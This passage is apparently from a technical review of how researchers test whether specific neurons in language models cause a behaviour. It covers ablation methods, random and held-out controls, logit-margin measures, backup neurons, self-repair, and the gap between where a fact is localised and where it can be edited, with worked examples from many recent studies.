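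| Intervention | Steady neuron | Varying neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | −1.04 | −0.40 |
| Mean ablation | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| Patching from the question about Sweden | −0.08 | −0.80 |
| Doubling | +1.04 | +0.40 |

Zeroing makes the steady neuron look more important, although its activation barely depends on the country. Patching identifies the varying neuron, whose activation differs between France and Sweden.

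### When zero is not a normal value

The steady neuron never has an activation near zero. If a researcher sets it to zero, the later layers receive an input unlike any in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

The clearest examples come from the residual stream, where *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that a few entries hold very large, nearly constant values. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, tested such entries in a wider range of models. Setting them to zero in Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to 18,441, but setting them to their averages left it at 7.26. The model therefore depends on these large values, even though they carry almost no information about the text. Zeroing had much less effect in Gemma-2-9B, where perplexity rose only from 6.38 to 7.09.

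The choice between zeroing and mean ablation often makes little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from each across grammar tests. In five model families whose average activations were close to zero, the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

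Zeroing would raise the activations of many English-specific neurons instead of switching them off. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, 63% to 72% of these neurons had a negative average gate output on English text. The negative neurons strongly affect the output language. To switch a model from English to another language, the researchers set its English neurons to their average values in other languages and the target language's neurons to their average values in that language. The switch worked in 75% of cases with the normally negative English neurons and in 15% with the normally positive ones.

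### How the other interventions can mislead

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can be as unnatural as setting it to zero. If the activation is always either +5 or −5, its average may be zero, a value it never takes. The average also depends on the texts used to compute it, so a researcher studying refusals would get one value from refused requests and another from Wikipedia.

Fixing units at a realistic constant value can still break a model. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 90 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that were highly active on four very different prompts. These units include channels in the attention layers as well as the feed-forward blocks. Zeroing all 90 reduced the model's scores to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual arithmetic and programming. Fixing the units at their averages over a response, or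 at their values on the first generated token, did the same. Unlike the massive activations, these units have to vary from token to token for the model to work.

Resampling uses values that the neurons actually take on other inputs, but a single input may give almost the same values as the original, so researchers should try several. The replacement can also create an unnatural combination, in which some neurons have values from one text and the rest have values from another.

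Patching can exaggerate how much a model needs a neuron. In the table above, patching the varying neuron reduced the lead by 0.80, twice as much as zeroing it, because the value from the question about Sweden favours "Stockholm". A large patching effect shows that a neuron can influence the answer, but the model might still answer correctly without it.

Scaling has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero, and scaling up makes a negative activation more negative. Large factors can also push activations beyond their normal range, which may have happened with the H-neurons. In two Qwen2.5 models, Ji and colleagues found that performance fell steeply whether they scaled their highly active units up or down, but held up under much larger changes to random units. If scaling up and scaling down both weaken a behaviour, the most likely explanation is general damage to the model.

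A programming mistake can also make the intervention change the wrong values. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found code that tried to zero one attention head by overwriting part of the attention layer's output, where the contributions of all the heads are already mixed. In GPT-2 small, the resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct intervention, and the two top-five lists of important heads had no heads in common. The equivalent mistake for neurons would be to overwrite entries of the feed-forward block's output h instead of the activations z.

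### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random neurons, with the same number from each layer | Changing any group of this size would have the same effect |
| Equally active neurons | Changing any strongly active group would have the same effect |
| Values from other inputs | The model needs only a constant signal from these neurons |
| Unrelated tasks | The neurons support many tasks besides this one |
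| General ability and fluency | The model has become worse at everything |
| Data not used for selection | The neurons looked effective by luck |

One random group is not enough, because random groups can differ greatly in their effects. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) drew ten groups of attention heads for each test. In one test on a model called OLMoE, ablating a random group changed accuracy by an average of −0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. A single draw could easily have given a drop or gain of 5 points. The paper reports that the selected heads had 34 times the average random effect, but this ratio is unreliable because, with ten draws, the average of −0.5 is uncertain by about 1.6 points. Giving the selected group's effect next to the range of random effects would be clearer.

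Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random groups of five from the same layers. Ablating the selected heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412, which cuts the probability by about a third. The random groups averaged 0.051, and 90% of them fell between 0.001 and 0.098. Huang could draw so many groups because the experiment had already measured each head separately, so each draw only required averaging five known effects. These averages don't measure the effect of ablating several heads together.

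Random neurons are a weak control if the selected neurons are unusually active. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, zeroing 90 random units lowered the general-knowledge score only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Nearly 10% of all units had to be zeroed at random to cause the same collapse as zeroing the 90 highly active ones. Zeroing a set of "refusal neurons" that included such units would therefore have a much larger effect than zeroing random neurons, whether or not the set had any special link to refusal.

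*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used a stricter control when studying how Llama-3.3-70B corrects itself when steered off course. It ablated 26 autoencoder features linked to self-correction, then three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly. Only ablating the selected features reduced self-correction. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* instead matched the size of the change, shifting random neurons by as many standard deviations as the selected language neurons. Shifting the random neurons raised the loss by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

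Tests of general ability should include both tasks and ordinary text, because perplexity alone can understate the damage. When Ji and colleagues zeroed the highly active units in Qwen3-8B, the model scored zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.74 to 19.53.

Testing the selected neurons on held-out data guards against choosing them by luck. If 1,000 neurons had no effect, but random variation gave their measured effects a standard deviation of 0.1, the 12 highest measurements would average about 0.26. On new examples, the same 12 neurons would average about zero.

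### The capital-city experiment

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) showed that a group of neurons can pass several of these checks without carrying any detectable information about the question. The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the answer margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other.

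Yavuz ranked the neurons in layers 14 and 21 by activation times gradient, then measured the effect of zeroing each one at the last token of the prompt. For each question, Yavuz selected the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.

Zeroing all 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 possible subsets of each group. The sum of the individual neurons' effects predicted a subset's effect almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). The results also held for other wordings of the same question. On ten new questions, zeroing the neurons selected earlier lowered the margin by 24%, while zeroing random neurons raised it by about 1%.

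When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. It changed by 0% when the other question had the same correct letter and rose by 1% when it had the other letter. Using the average over other questions also had no effect. These results suggest that the neurons may not help the model recall capitals, though that conclusion might otherwise seem reasonable.

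Zeroing the neurons lowered the margin more than resampling did because their activations were nearly constant. The activations had a typical magnitude of 2.53 but typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12, so zeroing changed an activation about 21 times as much as resampling did. If the effect is proportional to the change, resampling should lower the margin by only about 1%, which fits the results.

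The selection method made this outcome likely, because activation times gradient can be high for a neuron that has the same large activation on every question. Attribution patching between two questions about capitals would have given these neurons scores close to zero.

The experiment still supports a narrow control claim, since zeroing the neurons lowers the model's confidence in the correct letter. The signal seems to support the correct option whichever letter it has, perhaps by helping the model use the two-option format. Nothing in the results links the neurons to Paris or any other city. The study was small and used a small model, with one random group per question, but one counterexample is enough to show that a random control cannot establish what neurons represent. Resampling does not always give a negative result. In Yavuz's second experiment, which used two-step questions, substituting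 values from other questions did disrupt the answers.

### Testing the neurons on other tasks

Researchers can also check whether the neurons selected for one task matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for task A as:

gap_A = accuracy lost on A by zeroing A's neurons − average accuracy lost on A by zeroing other tasks' neurons

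The researchers studied six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to select neurons and 200 others for testing. They ranked neurons by attribution for each example and listed the top 10%, then selected the neurons that appeared in at least half of these lists.

The average gap was 29.4 percentage points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with RelP. Selecting attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks instead of neurons reduced it to 0.7 and 5.4 points respectively, because different tasks relied on many of the same blocks. The neuron groups were specific but far from complete, covering only about 4% of the neurons that ranked highly on a typical example. In one task, where the model must identify which of two people received something, zeroing the selected neurons did not reduce accuracy.

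Evidence that an effect is specific to one task can weaken in a larger test, as it did for Huang's heads. The selected heads affected a copying task more than arithmetic by 0.139 in log-probability, compared with an average difference of 0.011 for random heads. The probability of a difference this large among random groups was 0.078. In a larger repeat with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the probability rose to 0.274, although the heads' effect on copying held up.

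Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. In August 2026, they tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar inputs with different correct answers.

For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of neurons, or about 1,300 to 2,500 per model. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced these neurons' activations with their values on the alternative version of that second task. Suppose they selected neurons on two-number addition and tested them on a short program that prints 19. The model would read this program, but the selected neurons would take the values they have for a nearly identical program that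 prints 48. If the neurons matter for both tasks, the model should make more mistakes.

Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. (Averaging the six models' results separately gives 23.5 and 2.7 percentage points.) The difference appeared in every domain, although it was not statistically significant for social reasoning:

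| Domain of the selected neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Testing on a different task is a strong held-out test, and the other domains serve as unrelated tasks. The results support the claim that these neurons have more effect within their own domain than outside it. But tasks in the same domain often share a format too. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and most of the arithmetic tasks end in a number. Han and colleagues found that similar wording did not fully explain which neurons the tasks shared, but they did not run this check on the accuracy drops.

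The size of the drops also depends on the intervention. Han and colleagues repeated the test with averages and zeros in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. These are the losses within each domain, in percentage points:

| Domain | Alternative input | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

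All three methods reduced performance more within domains than between them. But values from the alternative input push the model towards a wrong answer, so this effect accounts for most of the loss in the first column. Setting the neurons to zero reduced performance in formal reasoning by only 6.2 points, which is a better indication of how much the model depends on them.

### Shifting a probe or shifting the output

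An intervention can change what a probe detects without changing what the model writes. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) tested for both kinds of change in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each linked to one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. The model had to name the trait each statement described, so the study covers how it classifies personality rather than the personality it displays.

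Harada and Hamada ranked neurons by how well their activations separated one trait's statements from the rest, and used the top 30% for each trait. To turn an "agreeableness" statement into an "extraversion" one, they set the extraversion neurons to the 99th percentile of their activations on extraversion statements, and the agreeableness neurons to the 1st percentile of their activations on the other statements.

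Changing neurons in layer 16 switched a probe on the residual stream to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, but seldom for another. The same change had almost no effect on the model's own answers. Even changing the top 30% of neurons in the whole model, about 137,000, produced the intended label at most about half the time. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead, and attempts to produce two other traits had little effect.

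The success with the probe is expected, because the neurons write directly to the residual stream that the probe reads, and Harada and Hamada chose neurons that differ between the same labels the probe had learned to separate. The change affects the answer only if it persists through all the later layers. They also selected and tested the neurons on the same 60 statements and report no random control, so some of the changed answers could come from the general disruption of setting so many neurons to extreme values. The probe result supports a claim about the model's internal state, but evidence that the intervention controls behaviour has to come from the output.

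### Choosing what to measure

The logit margin is the most sensitive common measure of the output, and can reveal effects too small to change the answer. In Yavuz's capital-city experiment, the margin dropped by 27%, but the model still chose the correct letter. If Yavuz had measured only accuracy, the 12 selected neurons would have looked as unimportant as the random ones.

Whether an intervention changes the model's answer depends on that answer's starting probability. Suppose an intervention always lowers the logit margin between two options by 1.5. If the margin starts at 6, the probability of the right answer falls only from 0.998 to 0.989. If it starts at 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.38, and the answer changes. The neurons have the same effect on the margin in both cases, but in the first the probability is saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that it hardly changes.

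Accuracy can also miss an intervention's effect when it starts near 100% or at zero. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of Huang's copying questions correctly and none of the arithmetic questions. An intervention could greatly lower the probability of the right answer in copying without changing any of the model's answers, and accuracy in arithmetic could not fall further. Huang therefore selected and tested the heads using the log-probability of the right answer, which could still change in both tasks.

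A floor effect can also hide a difference between a targeted intervention and its control. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed the six attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B and compared the result with removing six random layers. Average benchmark accuracy was almost the same, at 21.0% and 20.6%, but perplexity was 625 without the attention layers and averaged 41,154 without the random ones. A few extreme cases dominate that average, which came from only five trials with a standard deviation of 81,609.

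The margin compares only two tokens. If an intervention lowers the logits of "Paris" and "Stockholm" by 10 each, the margin stays the same, but the model may now write something else. Researchers should therefore also record which token the model chooses. Even that may not be enough for behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy, which can't be identified from a single token.

For these behaviours, researchers need to let the model write a full reply and have a person or another model judge it. Full replies are the closest to what users would see, and judging them can distinguish different kinds of damage. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how leaving a rubber band in a hot car would affect it. When they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical errors. When they zeroed the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical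 sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the difference occurs.

Free text is also more sensitive to details of the intervention. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), the researchers damaged models by replacing some weights with zeros or averages. The choice of replacement made little difference to which kinds of damage changed the models' predictions most, but some of the averages made the style of generated text more variable. Judges can also mistake garbled text for a change in behaviour, for example by counting an incoherent reply to a harmful request as a refusal. To prevent this, they should grade coherence separately and not know whether a reply came from the unchanged model, the model with the selected neurons altered, or the random control.

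## Testing whether the neurons are necessary or replaceable

A selected set of neurons can pass all the controls in the previous section even if several other sets would pass them too. The set would then control the behaviour, but the behaviour would not be localised to it, because other neurons could take its place.

### Necessary, sufficient and minimal sets

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set, with the rest of the model intact, makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if the model still shows the behaviour with only that set working normally. Arora and colleagues tested sufficiency by replacing the activation of every neuron outside a group with its average. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. One behaviour can have several minimal sets, and they may differ in size.

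Removing neurons one at a time can hide their importance if one neuron backs up another. Suppose neuron A raises the right answer's logit lead over its rival by 4, while the rest of the model lowers it by 2. Neuron B is inactive while A is active, but raises the lead by 3 if A is removed.

| Neurons removed | Lead of the right answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Right |
| A | 1 | Right |
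| B | 2 | Right |
| A and B | −2 | Wrong |

Removing A lowers the lead by only 1, although A contributes 4, and removing B changes nothing. A ranking based on single removals would therefore place A low and omit B. The behaviour needs at least one of the two neurons, but either is sufficient without the other, so there are two minimal sets. A researcher could discover that B is a backup by removing A first and then B, because removing B then lowers the lead by 3.

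Looking for correlated neurons would not reveal B, because A and B are never active together. A correlated neuron also isn't necessarily a replacement. Cavus and colleagues found close correlates for most of their H-neurons, and *Anchor 1 appendix* reports a correlation of 0.49 between a prominent H-neuron and one the probe gave no weight. Correlated neurons could help with detection, but only an intervention can show whether they would take over an H-neuron's effect.

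Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, define a different kind of sufficiency, based on forcing units to chosen values. A rule r fixes some units at set activations, and its precision on a prompt x is

Prec(r, x) = probability that the model, with r in force, gives the same next token on an edited version of x as it gives on x itself

The rule is sufficient if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, here 0.9. The search starts with the units that have the highest attribution and keeps each one that raises the precision. Once the precision reaches the threshold, the search drops any unit the rule doesn't need. On film-review sentences in Gemma-2-2B, the rules used 1.53 units on average and had a precision of 91.9%. Fixing the ten units with the highest attribution gave a precision of only 31.0%.

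These "neurons" come from a second model trained to imitate the first, so they are closer to learned features than to neurons. The rules set each unit to 6.5 times its highest recorded activation. Setting one or two units that high may produce a token whatever the rest of the model is doing. This is enough to control the output, but it doesn't show that the model normally produces the token through those units.

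### The Lion King demonstration

In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons it had found by attribution, the model answered "Simba", the hero. Yavuz reports that the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons and 0.91 without 18 random neurons from the same layers. The odds of "Scar" were therefore about 32 times higher with the random neurons removed, a difference of about 3.5 logits.

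The demonstration supports a control claim, since removing these neurons changes the answer to this riddle and removing random ones does not. But the essay does not report how Goodfire chose the size of the group, which values replaced the neurons' activations, or what happens when only some of them are removed. Four of these neurons might have been enough, and a different 18 might have worked as well.

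"Simba" is the answer to the first step of the riddle, identifying the main character. The 18 neurons may perform the second step, but weakening the model's reasoning in some other way might also have produced "Simba". Yavuz found that small models often give the intermediate answer to a two-step question even without any intervention.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

In November 2026, Yavuz studied these open questions in three smaller models, using 20 two-step questions. Each question is a chain from a subject to an intermediate answer, called the bridge, and then to a final answer, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The models answered nearly all the single steps but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. Yavuz kept the chains where the model answered both steps and the combined question correctly, with the final answer at least 1 logit ahead of the bridge.

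For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched them at the last token of the prompt. For example, the model read "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" while the 12 neurons took the values they have when the question is who the main character is. Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the bridge's first token had a higher logit than the right answer's, and again tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

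| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains flipped by the full group | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer (median) | 1 to 6 neurons (4) | 1 to 8 (2) | 1 to 7 (2) |
| Flipped chains with two separate subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median drop in the lead on the group's own chain | 152% | 189% | 182% |
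| Median drop in the lead on other chains | 18% | 9% | 11% |

A drop of more than 100% means the bridge overtakes the right answer. The patched models' written answers began with the bridge in 9 of 11, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10 chains. Patching twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer.

The full group was rarely necessary to flip the answer. On the Lion King chain, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma.

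When patching either of two separate subsets flips the answer, the subsets are not backups for one another. In the example with neurons A and B, removing A did little harm because B compensated. Here, neither subset compensates for a change to the other. This still counts against the localisation claim, because neurons outside the chosen subset can produce the same change. The same problem arises in Eswar and colleagues' work, where either of two largely different sets of weight rows could add refusal.

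How close the answer was to flipping also affects whether such separate subsets exist. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can lower the lead by 0.5. If the lead starts at 1.4, any three neurons flip the answer, and the 12 can be split into four separate trios. If it starts at 3.8, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap, even though the neurons are just as interchangeable as before.

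Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Yavuz found separate flipping subsets in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a lead below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, so it needs testing on new chains. The models also differed in which chains they could answer, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the question.

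Each group had nearly the same effect when Yavuz reworded its question, but a much weaker effect on other chains. The groups therefore seem tied to particular questions, unlike the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment. Still, patching a group with its values from a different combined question lowered the lead by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer and does not require information about the bridge.

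The type of intervention also affected which wrong answer the model gave. When Yavuz asked Qwen3-1.7B in which country the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, patching made it begin its answer with "Leonardo da Vinci". Zeroing a different group of 12 neurons, selected by the effect of zeroing them, made it answer "France". In its demonstration, Goodfire removed neurons, so Yavuz's patching results do not directly test that demonstration.

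The experiment was also small, with at most 11 chains per model, models of under 2 billion parameters and one random group per chain. Yavuz checked the separate subsets only by their logits, without having the model write out an answer. The selection method favoured neurons with strong individual effects and could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Separate flipping subsets may also exist outside the 12 neurons, so the counts in the table probably understate how often an alternative exists.

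### When single-neuron effects do not add up

In Yavuz's groups, adding up the single-neuron effects predicted a subset's effect fairly well (R² of 0.84 to 0.90), although the real effects were on average about a fifth smaller than the sums. A researcher could therefore estimate a small group's effect from a ranking of its members.

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found a case where this fails badly, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Mishra ablated neurons while the model worked on school mathematics problems and measured how much the loss on the reasoning tokens rose.

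The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that Mishra estimated as the smallest measurable effect. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, compared with 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100.

Mishra then tested 50 groups of 100 neurons. In all 50, the changes in loss from removing each neuron alone added up to a negative number, which would mean that removing the whole group lowers the loss. But removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases, so the sum had the wrong sign for those groups.

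Ranking these neurons individually would mostly reflect noise. The top of the list would change with the next sample of problems, and the scores would not predict the effect of removing several neurons together. Rankings can still help identify much larger sets. Removing the top 1% of neurons by estimated importance raised the loss by 0.70, compared with at most 0.085 for random groups.

Mishra concludes that the effects of removing single neurons cancel out. Backup neurons could explain part of the pattern, since removing one of them does little harm while removing them all does a lot. But a small measurement error could also explain it. The error would have to be systematic, because random errors would have made about half of the sums positive. A constant error of −0.00002 per neuron would be too small to notice in a single measurement, but over 100 neurons it would add up to −0.002. That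 would easily hide the groups' real effects, which were typically about a tenth as large as the summed single-neuron effects.

Yavuz's effects were much easier to measure than Mishra's. Yavuz chose neurons that strongly influenced one answer and patched at most 12 of them, at one token. This often shifted the lead by several logits, with a measurement error of at most half a logit. Mishra's neurons had tiny effects, averaged over long stretches of reasoning. The two results are compatible. Mishra's result comes from a single family of models.

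Researchers can check whether a ranking of neurons is stable by computing it separately on two halves of the data. If the two rankings disagree, they should measure the effects of groups of neurons directly.

### Self-repair

Components of a model often seem to make up for the loss of others, as neuron B did for A. Researchers call this self-repair. In GPT-2 small, for example, some attention heads seem to take over completing a sentence with the right person's name when the main heads for that task are missing. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that later layers of Chinchilla 7B compensated for the removal of earlier ones. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical serpent that grew new heads when it lost one.

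Some of this repair may be only apparent. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate for a removed one were already responding to it in the intact model, often by counteracting it. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the right answer's lead and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, so that together they contribute 3. If a researcher removes the first neuron's signal, the later neuron has nothing to respond to, and both contributions fall to zero. The lead drops by 3 instead of 5, which looks like partial repair but happens because the later neuron no longer subtracts 2.

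Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons in steps between their normal activations (λ = 1) and their activations on the paired statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and similar units contributed to the right verdict:

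contribution = baseline + γ × λ

They call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core neurons' signal weakens. For 68 of the 81 units, γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The responses were close to straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on only after a loss would have a flat response at first and then a rise. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range.

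The same equation shows another problem with zeroing. If a core neuron has an activation of 2 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the neutral midpoint is 1.5. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −3, far beyond the neuron's activation on the false statement. This reverses the signal instead of removing it, so a counterweight would respond much more strongly than it would to a neutral value.

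The removed neurons may still be replaceable even if the repair is only apparent. Some of the counterweights contributed almost nothing in the intact model and began to support the right verdict as the core neurons weakened. Such a unit is in practice a backup, even if its response is gradual and follows the same rule throughout. But a unit that only stops opposing the removed neurons hasn't replaced their contribution. Researchers therefore need to measure a unit's contribution before and after the removal.

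The evidence comes mainly from true-or-false judgements at one token position. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because their write vectors pointed towards or away from words about truth, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights, but the other three could work differently.

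### Set size and prompt

Before deciding whether a set of components is necessary, a researcher has to choose how many components the search may consider. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (October 2026), Kumar, Maity and colleagues showed how much this choice can matter. They looked for the components behind the common tendency of code models to write Python when the prompt does not specify a language. Their components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, each block containing thousands of neurons.

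They measured a model's preference as the total probability of tokens that begin code in a target language, such as "fn" in Rust, minus the total for tokens that begin Python code, such as "def". To find which components were responsible, they ablated each one, kept either the top 12 or the top 40, and reduced these to a smaller set where possible. They counted the preference as localised if patching the final set moved it towards the target language significantly more than patching random sets of the same size did.

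| Prompts | Models | Components considered | Settings that look localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions with a language tag | Base | 12 | 1 of 15 |
| Short functions with a language tag | Base | 40 | 6 of 15 |
| Short functions with a language tag | Instruction-tuned | 12 | 2 of 15 |
| Natural code | Base | 12 | 0 of 10 |

If Kumar and colleagues had stopped at 12 components, they would have concluded that the preference is almost never localised in base models. With a limit of 40, they found it localised in 40% of settings, where a setting is one model with one target language. Only one setting passed with both limits.

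The change was largest for PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With 12 candidates, patching the final set moved the preference by −0.01. With 40, patching moved it by 1.25, enough to make the model prefer PHP after a Python prompt. This final set had only four components, so it would have fit within the limit of 12. Some of the four probably ranked below twelfth when ablated one at a time. Neuron B in the earlier example would be missed in the same way.

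A larger limit can also let in harmful components. In five cases, patching the selected set pushed the model significantly away from the target language. Each time, the search had failed to find a smaller set and returned all its candidates. Kumar and colleagues found that patching late components tended to do damage because the patched activations came from a different context. They therefore treat these five results as failed searches.

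The prompts mattered even more. The tagged prompts required the model to choose a language at the next token, and its preference differed by about 1.6 out of a possible 2 between target-language and Python prompts. With natural code, the difference was about 0.01. The scored position in natural code often comes where no new function is about to begin, so neither "fn" nor "def" is likely. An intervention could not reveal which components produce the preference when there was almost no preference to change.

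Neither set of prompts fully represents ordinary use. On ten simple requests with no language tag, the models favoured Python in 12 of the 15 settings, but much less strongly than on the tagged prompts. Components found with tagged prompts may therefore help the model follow a language tag but not explain why it favours Python when there is no tag.

Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of set sizes. For neurons, a researcher could plot the effect of removing the top 10, 30, 100 and 300 alongside the effect of removing random sets of the same sizes. If the effect levels off after 30, the rest of the list probably adds little. If it keeps growing, there is no clear cutoff between the neurons that matter and the rest.

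### Where a fact is located and where to edit it

Researchers often support a localisation claim by editing the neurons or weights they identified, as Dai and colleagues did with knowledge neurons. If the edit replaces one fact with another, the original fact may seem to have been stored there.

Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using causal tracing. In this method, a researcher adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer recalls the fact, then restores the normal activity at one place at a time. The researcher assumes that the fact is stored in the places where this best recovers the right answer. Hase and colleagues found that these places did not predict where an edit would work best.

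One reason is that an edit can override a fact without changing the part of the model that supplies it. Suppose layer 6 gives "Paris" a lead of 3 logits over "Rome". An edit in layer 20 that adds 5 to the logit for "Rome" changes the answer, but layer 6 still supplies "Paris". If a later change reverses the edit, the original answer returns.

Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit does not show that the edited component was necessary for the change, or that it was the best one to edit. To find out, a researcher has to make the same edit in other places. If it works equally well there, its success at the traced location is weak evidence of where the fact is.
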